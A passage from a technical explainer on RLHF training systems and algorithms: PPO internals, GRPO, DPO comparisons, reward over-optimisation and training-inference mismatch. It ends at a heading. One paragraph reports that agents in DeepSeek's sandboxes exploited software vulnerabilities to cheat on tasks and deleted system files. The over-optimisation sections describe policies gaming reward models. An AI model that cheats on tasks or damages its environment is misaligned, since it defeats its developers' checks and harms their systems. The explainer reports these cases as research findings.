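Castricato said the number of machines wasn't the main difficulty. The library generated its rollouts with one inference server, but its training software, Megatron, was built to work with another. The group needed a fast way to copy changing weights across the network into a running server, and he didn't think they ever found a very effective one. He doubted that Nvidia had solved the problem either. Off-the-shelf tools that speed up a model by compiling it in advance made this harder because the weights kept changing after compilation.

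Castricato estimated from memory that the system also spent about 80% of its processing time on ordinary CPU work. If that is close to right, the expensive GPUs were idle for much of the run. PPO requires a great many rollouts for each update, and Python code was too slow at passing them between generation and training, so the group considered writing that part in a faster language such as Rust. Castricato added that people running PPO on models of 20 billion parameters don't realise how many of these constraints exist.

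Lambert, who was interviewing him, contrasted this with companies such as Anthropic, which had designed their training infrastructure expecting that a model would have to generate text from successive checkpoints. CarperAI was joining together tools that other people had written for separate purposes. Its account is therefore good evidence of how hard PPO was with the open software of 2022 and 2023, but weaker evidence about PPO in general, because later frameworks set out to fix these problems.

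### How frameworks place models and move weights

A framework first has to assign the models to GPUs. If all the models share the same GPUs, they take turns, and the system may have to move unused models to CPU memory to make room. If each model has its own GPUs, some work can happen in parallel, such as training the policy and the critic, but the reward model's GPUs sit idle while the policy generates responses.

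The frameworks available in early 2024 each supported one arrangement. Sheng and colleagues compared HybridFlow with three of them by running PPO on up to 128 GPUs, with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Framework | Placement | Weights for generation | HybridFlow's average speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | All models share all GPUs | Rearranges them every step | 3.67× | 7.84× |
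| OpenRLHF | Each model has its own GPUs | Keeps a second copy | 3.25× | 5.93× |
| NeMo-Aligner | Policy with reference, critic with reward model | Uses the training layout | 12.52× | 20.57× |

The smallest gain in any of the tests was 1.53× over OpenRLHF, for a 7-billion-parameter model on all 128 GPUs. That test used ReMax, a method without a critic.

The developers made these measurements themselves, against 2024 versions of rival software. The largest gain is the least informative because the NeMo-Aligner version they tested had no KV cache, so generation took up to 81.2% of each step. The other two comparisons are fairer, and a threefold gain there could cut a three-day run to one day. The tests also forced every response to the same length, so they left out the time that real training often spends waiting for the longest response to finish.

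Some of HybridFlow's gain comes from choosing which models share GPUs to suit each job. The four models can be grouped in 15 ways, from all together to all apart, and the software estimates the speed of each before training starts. This search took at most half an hour. With equal-sized models, sharing GPUs was fastest on clusters of 16 to 64 GPUs. For 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, complete separation was fastest, with 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the critic, and 16 each for the reference and reward models. A developer who used one fixed arrangement could therefore lose speed when the cluster or the models changed size.

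Another part comes from more efficient resharding. In a small example, four GPUs each hold one quarter of the policy for training, and generation will use two copies, each split into halves. The obvious assignment gives GPUs 1 and 3 the first half of the model, and GPUs 2 and 4 the second half. GPU 2 then holds the second quarter for training but needs the third and fourth for generation, so it can't reuse any weights and has to store both sets.

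HybridFlow gives the first half of the model to GPUs 1 and 2, and the second half to GPUs 3 and 4. Each GPU already has one of the two quarters it needs, so it fetches one quarter of the model instead of three and stores no duplicate weights. In the most favourable case, with 70-billion-parameter models, HybridFlow cut the time for this transition by 89.1%, or 78.2 seconds per step.

HybridFlow also changes how people write the training loop. In older systems, each model ran its own program, which had to send and receive data at exactly the right moments, so changing the algorithm meant editing several programs together. HybridFlow has one control program that calls each model in turn and leaves the distributed computation to code underneath. PPO takes eight lines in this style, and adding a separate safety model, as Safe-RLHF does, takes five more. The complexity is now in the framework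 itself, which has about 12,000 lines of Python on top of other large libraries, but a user who keeps to supported methods rarely has to deal with it.

A single controller program can become a bottleneck when the data are large. Wu, Chang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) calculated in *G-Core* that 1,024 samples with 32 high-resolution images each would occupy at least 768 GB of the controller's memory. Their framework divides the data among several controllers. They also run generation, scoring and training as separate processes, because some training libraries keep global settings that conflict when two models share a process. They say a company can't count on open-source maintainers to fix such faults on its schedule, so it has to plan around them.

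Wu and colleagues argue that sharing GPUs is the simpler choice in many cases. Swapping a 32-billion-parameter model in or out of GPU memory takes 30 to 60 seconds, while generating and training take tens of minutes. A later paper from largely the same group, *WeChat-YATT* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), puts the swap time at about 20 seconds with SGLang.

Sharing GPUs works less well when the system discards and replaces many rollouts. Some methods drop a prompt if the responses to it were all right or all wrong, because the policy can't learn anything from them. As the policy improves, it gets more prompts completely right, so the system has to switch between generating and scoring more often to replace them. In this case, G-Core keeps the policy and a text-generating reward model on separate GPUs during those two stages, then uses all the GPUs for training. It also adjusts how the GPUs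 are divided during a run, because responses can grow longer and make the original split unsuitable.

### Asynchronous training and stale rollouts

In the loop described so far, training can't start until the last rollout is finished, and generation can't resume until training is done, so one very long response can hold up a whole cluster. A partial remedy is to send each response for scoring as soon as it is complete, while the policy is still generating the longer ones. Besta and colleagues report that RLHFuse, which overlaps work within a step in this way, raised throughput by up to 3.7 times.

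Asynchronous training lets generation continue while the policy is being updated. Suppose one set of GPUs takes seven minutes to generate and score a batch, and another takes three minutes to train on it. A step takes ten minutes if each set waits for the other, but if they overlap, a new batch is ready every seven minutes. The gain comes entirely from less waiting, since the amount of computation stays the same. The generating GPUs also need their own copy of the policy's weights, which takes another 140 GB of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model.

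The drawback is that some rollouts are stale, meaning that an older version of the policy produced them. A long response might begin under version 10 and end after the trainer has reached version 13. PPO can correct for small differences by comparing how likely each token was under the old and new policies, and it limits how far a single update can go. When the difference is large, that limit starts to hold the policy near an outdated version of itself. Besta and colleagues describe a remedy from a system called AReaL, which corrects for the policy that generated the response but measures the size of the update from a more recent version.

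When rollouts can be stale, engineers have more to monitor, including the rollouts' age, the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and how often PPO's limit takes effect. Wu and colleagues found that many algorithm engineers considered the trade-off an extra mental burden. If a run learns badly, the cause could be rollouts that are too old, as well as the reward model or the settings.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning, according to its report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). Generation and training share GPUs. Once enough samples have accumulated, the system interrupts the unfinished rollouts, trains the model, and then resumes each rollout from the token where it stopped, with its cache intact.

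DeepSeek tried three rules for when to start new rollouts. It first added a full batch after each training iteration, and the training metrics swung violently. It then started a new prompt whenever all the responses to an earlier one were complete, but a single slow response could stall the process. It settled on counting finished responses from any prompt and starting a new prompt once there are enough.

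Asynchrony also changes which responses reach the trainer. Short responses finish first, so they dominate the early batches, and the policy may learn to be needlessly brief. DeepSeek can discard some of these early short samples and limit how many rollouts each dataset has in progress. It also caps the share of stale data and excludes tokens that are too old from the update. DeepSeek says the whole change substantially improved rollout efficiency, but gives no figure.

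### What 2026 systems look like

*Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes one of the largest publicly documented systems. The American company Reflection trained a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. Its reinforcement learning system had a peak allocation of 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference, or about 4.5 inference GPUs for every training GPU. Twelve production jobs processed more than 80 million rollouts, and the wider campaign passed 100 million in four weeks.

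Reflection runs training and generation separately, whereas DeepSeek alternates them on the same GPUs. Beam's inference servers pull new weights directly from the trainer's memory and check them before use. CarperAI never got this kind of transfer working well. Servers update at different times, so one rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the policy, and the system records which version produced each token.

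Those records showed that the largest part of the staleness came from differences in version between rollouts in the same group. GRPO, the method Reflection used for its preference training, compares several responses to one prompt, so the earliest response in a group becomes stale while the slowest one finishes. Running more rollouts at once didn't always help. In a test before the main run, exceeding the servers' capacity made each rollout slower without producing more of them.

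Keeping the system running took continual adjustment. The engineers increased the number of rollouts in progress when the trainer was short of data, and reduced it when the data grew too stale. Some jobs ran out of memory even though every response was within the length limit. This happened because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and repetitive text had sent too many tokens to the same few. Rollout workers could recover from isolated faults on their own, but a trainer failure meant restarting the job from a saved checkpoint and regenerating some of the lost work.

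### How much of this comes from preference training?

These GPU counts cover the infrastructure Reflection built for post-training as a whole, so they set only a loose upper limit on what the preference work needed. Reflection trained two specialist models and then merged them. One learned coding, mathematics, search and other tasks that mostly use tools, through what the report describes as high-compute reinforcement learning. The other learned helpfulness, safety and conversation.

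Agent tasks need infrastructure that conversations don't. A software agent runs commands, reads the results and tries again, so each attempt needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. DeepSeek-AI reports needing millions of sandboxes at once. To provide them, the company built its own scheduling system and raised the number of containers one machine could run from about 1,000 to more than 2,500.

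The agents also caused damage that a policy can't cause if it only writes answers to questions. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities to cheat on their tasks, while others deleted system files and crashed their environments. DeepSeek had to restrict what each sandbox could do and count a crash as a failed attempt.

Verifiable rewards remove the need for a reward model, which saves GPU memory, but a coding task may need a machine to run its tests. Tasks with verifiable rewards also tend to produce long rollouts of very uneven length, which are the main reason to accept the complications of asynchronous training. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, the agents kept resubmitting growing histories of commands and results. For much of the run, the system processed more new input tokens than it generated, even though it found over 94% of the earlier text in its cache.

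The preference training in Beam was simpler. Reflection kept only the user's first message from each training conversation. A judge model compared the policy's final answer with a stored answer from another model on nine qualities, such as correctness, focus and tone, and the result became the reward. Every two weeks, people rated new responses to 200 to 300 prompts so that the engineers could check and recalibrate the judges. This specialist also trained on some tool-use tasks, but the conversational part needed no sandboxes. It still needed rollouts from the current policy, a separate model to score them, and a way to keep sending new weights to the generator.

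## Why does RLHF with reinforcement learning fail so easily?

A reinforcement learning system can run for days without an error message and still leave the model worse than before. The cause can be a detail of PPO, a mistake in the reward model that training exploits, or tiny numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it.

### What PPO does with each token

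PPO makes several updates on each batch of rollouts, so the policy soon differs from the version that generated the batch. For a token $y_t$ in a response to prompt $x$, the ratio

$$u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

measures how much more likely the token has become since then. Before the first update it equals 1. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, write the objective that PPO maximises as

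$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(u_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(u_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Before each token, the critic predicts the reward still to come, and this prediction, $V_t$, is the baseline for comparison. The critic is trained to minimise the squared difference between $V_t$ and the reward that followed.

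The advantage estimate turns these predictions into credit for individual tokens. The reward model scores only the finished response, so an earlier token's own reward $r_t$ is just its share of the KL penalty. The estimate starts from how much each token changed the outlook, $\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$, and adds the later changes at a discount:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

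Suppose a three-token response gets a final score of 1, and ignore the KL penalty:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Change in outlook, $\delta_t$ | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Advantage with $\lambda=0$ | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Advantage with $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Advantage with $\lambda=1$ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

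With $\lambda=0$, token 2 becomes less likely only because the critic's prediction fell after it, so an inaccurate critic assigns credit wrongly. With $\lambda=1$, each token gets credit for everything that followed, including random variation in later tokens, which makes the estimate noisy. Values slightly below 1 are a compromise.

Clipping limits how much PPO can gain from one batch. If $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability by more than 20% adds nothing further to the objective, so the token stops contributing to the update. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by 20%. If an update has instead made such a token 30% more likely, the minimum in the formula keeps the full penalty, so later updates can still correct the mistake.

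Clipping measures change from the policy that generated the latest batch, while the KL penalty measures change from the reference model. Both are necessary because small changes compound across batches. A token that becomes 20% more likely with each batch is about six times as likely after ten.

### Details that decide whether a run works

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. They chose summaries because they are short and a bad one is easy to recognise. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds, and wrote down 25 details of the pipeline. Several of these can ruin a run without stopping the program:

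- Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time, so $u_t$ is no longer 1 before the first update and the measured KL penalty becomes unreliable.
- Many programs use one token both to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to a common length. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to stop.
- The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end-of-text token. In one example its output there was 0.65, but it was as low as −7.04 earlier in the same response. Code that reads the wrong position trains the policy on meaningless numbers.
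- A response that reaches the length limit has no end-of-text token, and so no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such responses a fixed score of −1, which also discouraged rambling.
- Dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, although they were about as good as others of the same length.

With these details, the group used a single learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO at every model size, without searching for the best value. This counts against the idea that PPO always needs extensive tuning. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Finding the details took expertise, but anyone can now copy them from the published code. The task was easy, though, with summaries of at most 53 tokens.

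RLHF is harder to get right for conversation. Zheng and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant with a plain version of PPO. The reward rose and the training loss converged, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses to be better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model scored highly. The useful warning signs were longer responses, a growing KL divergence from the SFT model, and falling perplexity, which meant that the policy assigned higher probability to its own text.

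They then tested common remedies one at a time. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no difference. Normalising rewards and cutting off extreme values helped for a while, but the trends suggested that training would still collapse later. A per-token KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 gave lasting stability. Anthropic had earlier used a weight of 0.001 and seen little effect, so a setting from one laboratory may not suit another.

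Training the critic alone before starting PPO also helped, because an untrained critic gives the policy no consistent direction early in a run. Louis Castricato told Interconnects that CarperAI needed the same step for its largest models. Skipping SFT badly damaged the model's language ability.

In one experiment, a reward model trained for 200 steps was about as accurate on test pairs as one trained for the full 1,000, yet PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs therefore doesn't show whether a reward model is ready for reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to check the parts of the pipeline separately.

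Zheng and colleagues combined the best settings into a version called PPO-max, which stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, people preferred its responses to the SFT model's by 62% to 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the preference was only 44% to 30%. PPO also lowered the Chinese model's scores on a multi-subject exam, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the run made the drop smaller. The researchers tuned for stability more than for quality, mostly on a small set of Chinese data, so their settings are a reasonable starting point but may not be the best.

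### Launching many runs and stopping most of them

In his interview with Interconnects, Castricato said the main difference between good and bad PPO libraries was early stopping, which he called "way more powerful than people admit". A developer can usually tell within three or four gradient steps whether to end a run. His example was to launch 300 runs, stop about 99% of them, and get a promising model from the remaining three within a day or two.

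This is one practitioner's account, with round numbers and no published data. He also suspected that OpenAI relied heavily on early stopping, but said he didn't know whether the company still used PPO.

If Lambert is right about how early the signs of failure appear, the discarded runs use little computation. Huang and colleagues' schedule of a million responses, in batches of 512 with four updates per batch, comes to about 7,800 updates. Stopping 297 runs after four updates each would use 1,188 updates, or 15% of one full run, plus the time to start them all. The method mostly requires software that can launch and monitor hundreds of jobs, and someone who knows which signs matter. Lambert gave the example of the critic and the KL divergence behaving oddly at the same time.

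Early screening can't catch every failure, because the collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw developed gradually, and some of the runs described below looked healthy for hundreds of steps.

### The score rises while quality falls

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it misjudges some responses. Zheng and colleagues found that one of their reward model's worst errors was scoring a false biography of the gymnast Zou Kai well above a correct but shorter one. Such errors barely affect accuracy on a test set, but PPO pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, including the errors, a problem known as reward over-optimisation.

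Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs ended with higher rewards than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun to run words together, producing strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The KL divergences were about 50 and 85, so a penalty strength of 0.05 subtracted only 2.5 and 4.25 points, less than the policy gained in score from the reward model. A weak reward model may have been the cause, since the 1-billion-parameter one agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones.

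Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold model's score. They also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without training the policy.

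The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Under the formula, whatever the constants, a run loses everything it gained once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

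Larger proxies and more data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons brought no improvement. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score that PPO could reach at a given KL divergence. It only made the run settle sooner, much like early stopping, though they warned that this result might depend on the training settings. This seems to conflict with the importance Zheng and colleagues gave the penalty, but they were measuring something else. A penalty can keep a long run from drifting into nonsense without making the reward model more trustworthy.

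Newer work adds the amount of preference data to the formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. This fitted their results closely, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. Allowing more movement than the data support brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The returns on data are also slow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the maximum gain by only 41%.

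Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a direct reweighting of responses. Their KL values don't carry over to PPO, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more KL for the same effect. But Aouad and colleagues' theoretical upper bound applies to any method that learns from the same comparisons, at least in a simplified model where the quality of each response is an independent random draw. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

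### When two engines disagree about the same token

PPO's ratio $u_t$ depends on the probability each token had when the policy generated it. But the inference engine and the training software add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly even with the same weights. Responses meant to come from the current policy therefore effectively come from a slightly different one.

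The average difference is tiny, but a few tokens differ a lot. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports gaps in log-probability of nearly 1.0, meaning one engine assigned the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable, because a rounding difference can send a token to different subnetworks.

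To test whether this mismatch alone can ruin training, the researchers built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities exactly match the training software's. They compared it with the standard engine, vLLM, on mathematics problems. They first used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO that makes one update per batch and needs no clipping. The two runs on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model differed only in the mismatch. The vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then declined. Its score on a held-out mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the VeXact run reached 0.534.

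They repeated the comparison using GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. There are two ways to get the old probability for the ratio, and both failed with vLLM:

| Source of the old probability | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact, where both engines agree | Stayed around 0.93 |
| Training software recomputes it | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to near zero |
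| vLLM reports it | Fell to about 0.4 |

When the training software recomputed the values, the measured KL divergence stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so an engineer monitoring the divergence would have had no warning. Using vLLM's own values fixes the ratio, but the update still improves the policy as the training software computes it, which differs slightly from the policy that generates the next batch. In the first ten steps of one small test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, whereas none did with VeXact.

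Developers who can't remove the mismatch can correct for it. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its training probability to its inference probability, with a cap so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate. Combining this with a rule that discards whole responses with too much mismatch came close to VeXact's results, but it also throws away some useful data. Without an exact engine to compare against, the thresholds are largely guesswork.

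A bad guess can be worse than no correction. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared corrections on three mixture-of-experts models. Their own method tightens the cap for tokens that the model is confident about. These are average scores over five mathematics tests for the smallest of the three, with 2.7 billion active parameters:

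| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| No correction | 31.0% |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4% |
| Fixed cap of 1.13 | 8.9% |
| IcePop, which ignores tokens outside a fixed range | 34.2% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 34.8% |

Their lead over IcePop is small. The gap between the two fixed caps is more informative, because one setting in a correction meant to stabilise training destroyed most of the model's ability.

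All of these experiments used verifiable rewards. The mismatch arises before the response is scored, so it also affects preference training, but none of them measured how much harm it does there. Conversational responses are usually much shorter than the thousands of tokens these runs allowed, which may limit the harm.

### Doing without the critic

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, attributes PPO's early dominance to its ability to use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifts. But PPO came from robotics and games, where policies are often trained from scratch. Lambert said in the Castricato interview that people wrongly expected the tricks for learning from scratch to apply to fine-tuning. Ahmadian and colleagues similarly argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that a simpler method was enough because a model already produces sensible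 responses after SFT.

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, raises the probability of a response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged and makes it less noisy. PPO trains a critic to supply this baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues instead sampled several responses to each prompt and used the average reward of the others:

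$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses. Every token in the response gets the same advantage.

GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, but it keeps PPO's clipping and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Its objective is the average of $J_i$ over the $G$ responses, where

$$J_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(u_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(u_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big),\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

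If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The REINFORCE version gives −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4.

Both methods remove the critic, along with its learning rate, warm-up and memory use, so the developer no longer has to check whether a bad critic caused a failed run. But the system must generate several responses to each prompt, and it can't reward a good sentence and penalise a bad one within the same response.

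GRPO gives scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 exactly the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, so differences that may be noise in the reward model count as much as real ones. It also divides by the response length $|y_i|$, so each token of a bad 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the correction it would get in a 100-token response, which can favour long, bad responses.

Treating a whole response as one unit can work even on long tasks. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents on tasks lasting up to five hours. They used no critic, and for most tasks they compared groups of 16 attempts. Every token from every agent on a team got the same advantage. Average scores on held-out tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

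Removing the critic doesn't make the reward model more reliable. Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even with best-of-n sampling, which uses no critic, clipping or policy updates. Removing the critic doesn't fix the mismatch problem either, since training with vLLM broke down under both REINFORCE and GRPO. Zarov and colleagues avoided much of the mismatch by using one engine and one copy of the weights for generation and training. They also computed the final token scores at higher precision and reused the subnetwork choices from generation during training. Offline DPO needs none of these measures, because the same software can compute every probability in its loss.

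## With the same data, how far apart are the results of PPO and DPO?

PPO and DPO results differ little on general assistant tasks, but the gap can be very large on programming contest problems. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave both methods the same preference data and found PPO ahead by an average of 0.7 points out of 100. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of the contest problems after PPO and none after DPO.

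The comparisons available in late 2023, from the Starling team and Nvidia, were much weaker evidence. Nvidia's comparison, published with its HelpSteer dataset, used a DPO learning rate of $9\times10^{-6}$. Interconnects reported that DPO seemed to need rates closer to $5\times10^{-7}$, 18 times lower.

### General assistant tasks

Ivison and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter open model built on Llama 2. For each of five datasets, they trained one copy of the model with DPO. For PPO, they trained a reward model of the same size on the same pairs, then ran PPO against it with prompts from the same dataset. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each and tested every model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The starting model averaged 56.8.

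| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, and its average lead was statistically significant (p < 0.05). It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The two methods were about level on factual knowledge and following instructions.

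Most of these differences come from single datasets. PPO's safety lead comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where its model scored 79.4 and DPO's scored 67.3. Across the other four datasets, DPO's models were slightly safer on average. Nectar accounts for most of PPO's lead in reasoning, where the gap was 5.4 points, and most of its deficit in truthfulness, where the gap was 8.0 points.

Coding is the only category in which PPO beat DPO on every dataset. DPO lowered the average coding score from 45.1 to 43.5, while PPO raised it to 46.4, so about half of PPO's lead comes from the drop under DPO. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that models trained with PPO were far more likely to work through reasoning and maths problems step by step, even without examples of that style in the prompt. They suggest this may have caused the reasoning gains.

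Xu and colleagues compared the methods on conversation, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the two models' responses to 100 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. It preferred PPO's response 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five.

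A separate reward model, not used in training, showed a clearer gap, giving the SFT model 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.1-point lead that Ivison and colleagues found on the same dataset, although they used a larger model and fewer pairs. The kind of test probably matters too. PPO trains directly for a high reward model score, so scoring by another reward model may suit it better than maths or coding tests do.

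On safety, the result depended heavily on how the researchers prepared DPO. Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and scored helpfulness relative to a model released by the dataset's developers. All of these runs used Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters:

| Method and preparation | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO after general SFT | 1.69 | 99.5% |
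| PPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |
| DPO after general SFT | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs where both responses were unsafe | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs where both were safe | −2.86 | 95.8% |

These DPO runs all used the same loss function, but their share of safe responses ranged from 55.4% to 95.8%. Xu and colleagues used the last row for their main comparison, which was the safest of these runs but not the most helpful. None of these offline DPO runs matched the better PPO run on safety or helpfulness. An iterative version of DPO, trained over four rounds on the model's own new responses, reached 99.9% safe responses, but its helpfulness score was only −2.96.

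### What a change of dataset does

Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO on 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback, with the same starting model and tests. This table gives the results for ten of the datasets, used at full size or capped at 500,000 pairs. Models trained on the other four scored between 56.9 and 57.2.

| Dataset | Source of preferences | Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
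| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| SHP-2 | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| *No preference training* | | | *56.8* |
| AlpacaFarm | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
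| Chatbot Arena (2023) | People | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |

Results from the best and worst datasets differ by 9.5 points, about eight times PPO's largest lead over DPO on any dataset. The two Chatbot Arena datasets widen the gap because they lowered safety scores so much. Without them, the gap is 4.8 points, still four times PPO's largest lead. Dataset size was a poor predictor of results, since HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF with one-seventeenth of the pairs.

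The first two rows differ only in how the researchers turned GPT-4's ratings into preferences. One version uses a single overall rating, while the other averages separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Switching to the averaged ratings gained 0.7 points, as much as PPO's average lead, and required no reinforcement learning.

Ivison and colleagues tested the full list of datasets only with DPO, so the ranking might have been different under PPO. But the five datasets they used with both methods ranked in the same order under each, which suggests that good data helps both.

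On the study's overall averages, the best dataset added 4.2 points to the SFT model, and replacing DPO with PPO on that dataset added another 1.2. These averages are a fairer comparison than the often-quoted gains of 8% from better data and 2.5% from PPO, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference methods, puts side by side. Both of those figures are maximum gains, and they come from different categories. The 8% is for instruction following and truthfulness, measured against the SFT model, and the 2.5% is for maths, measured against DPO.

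### What a 70-billion-parameter reward model adds

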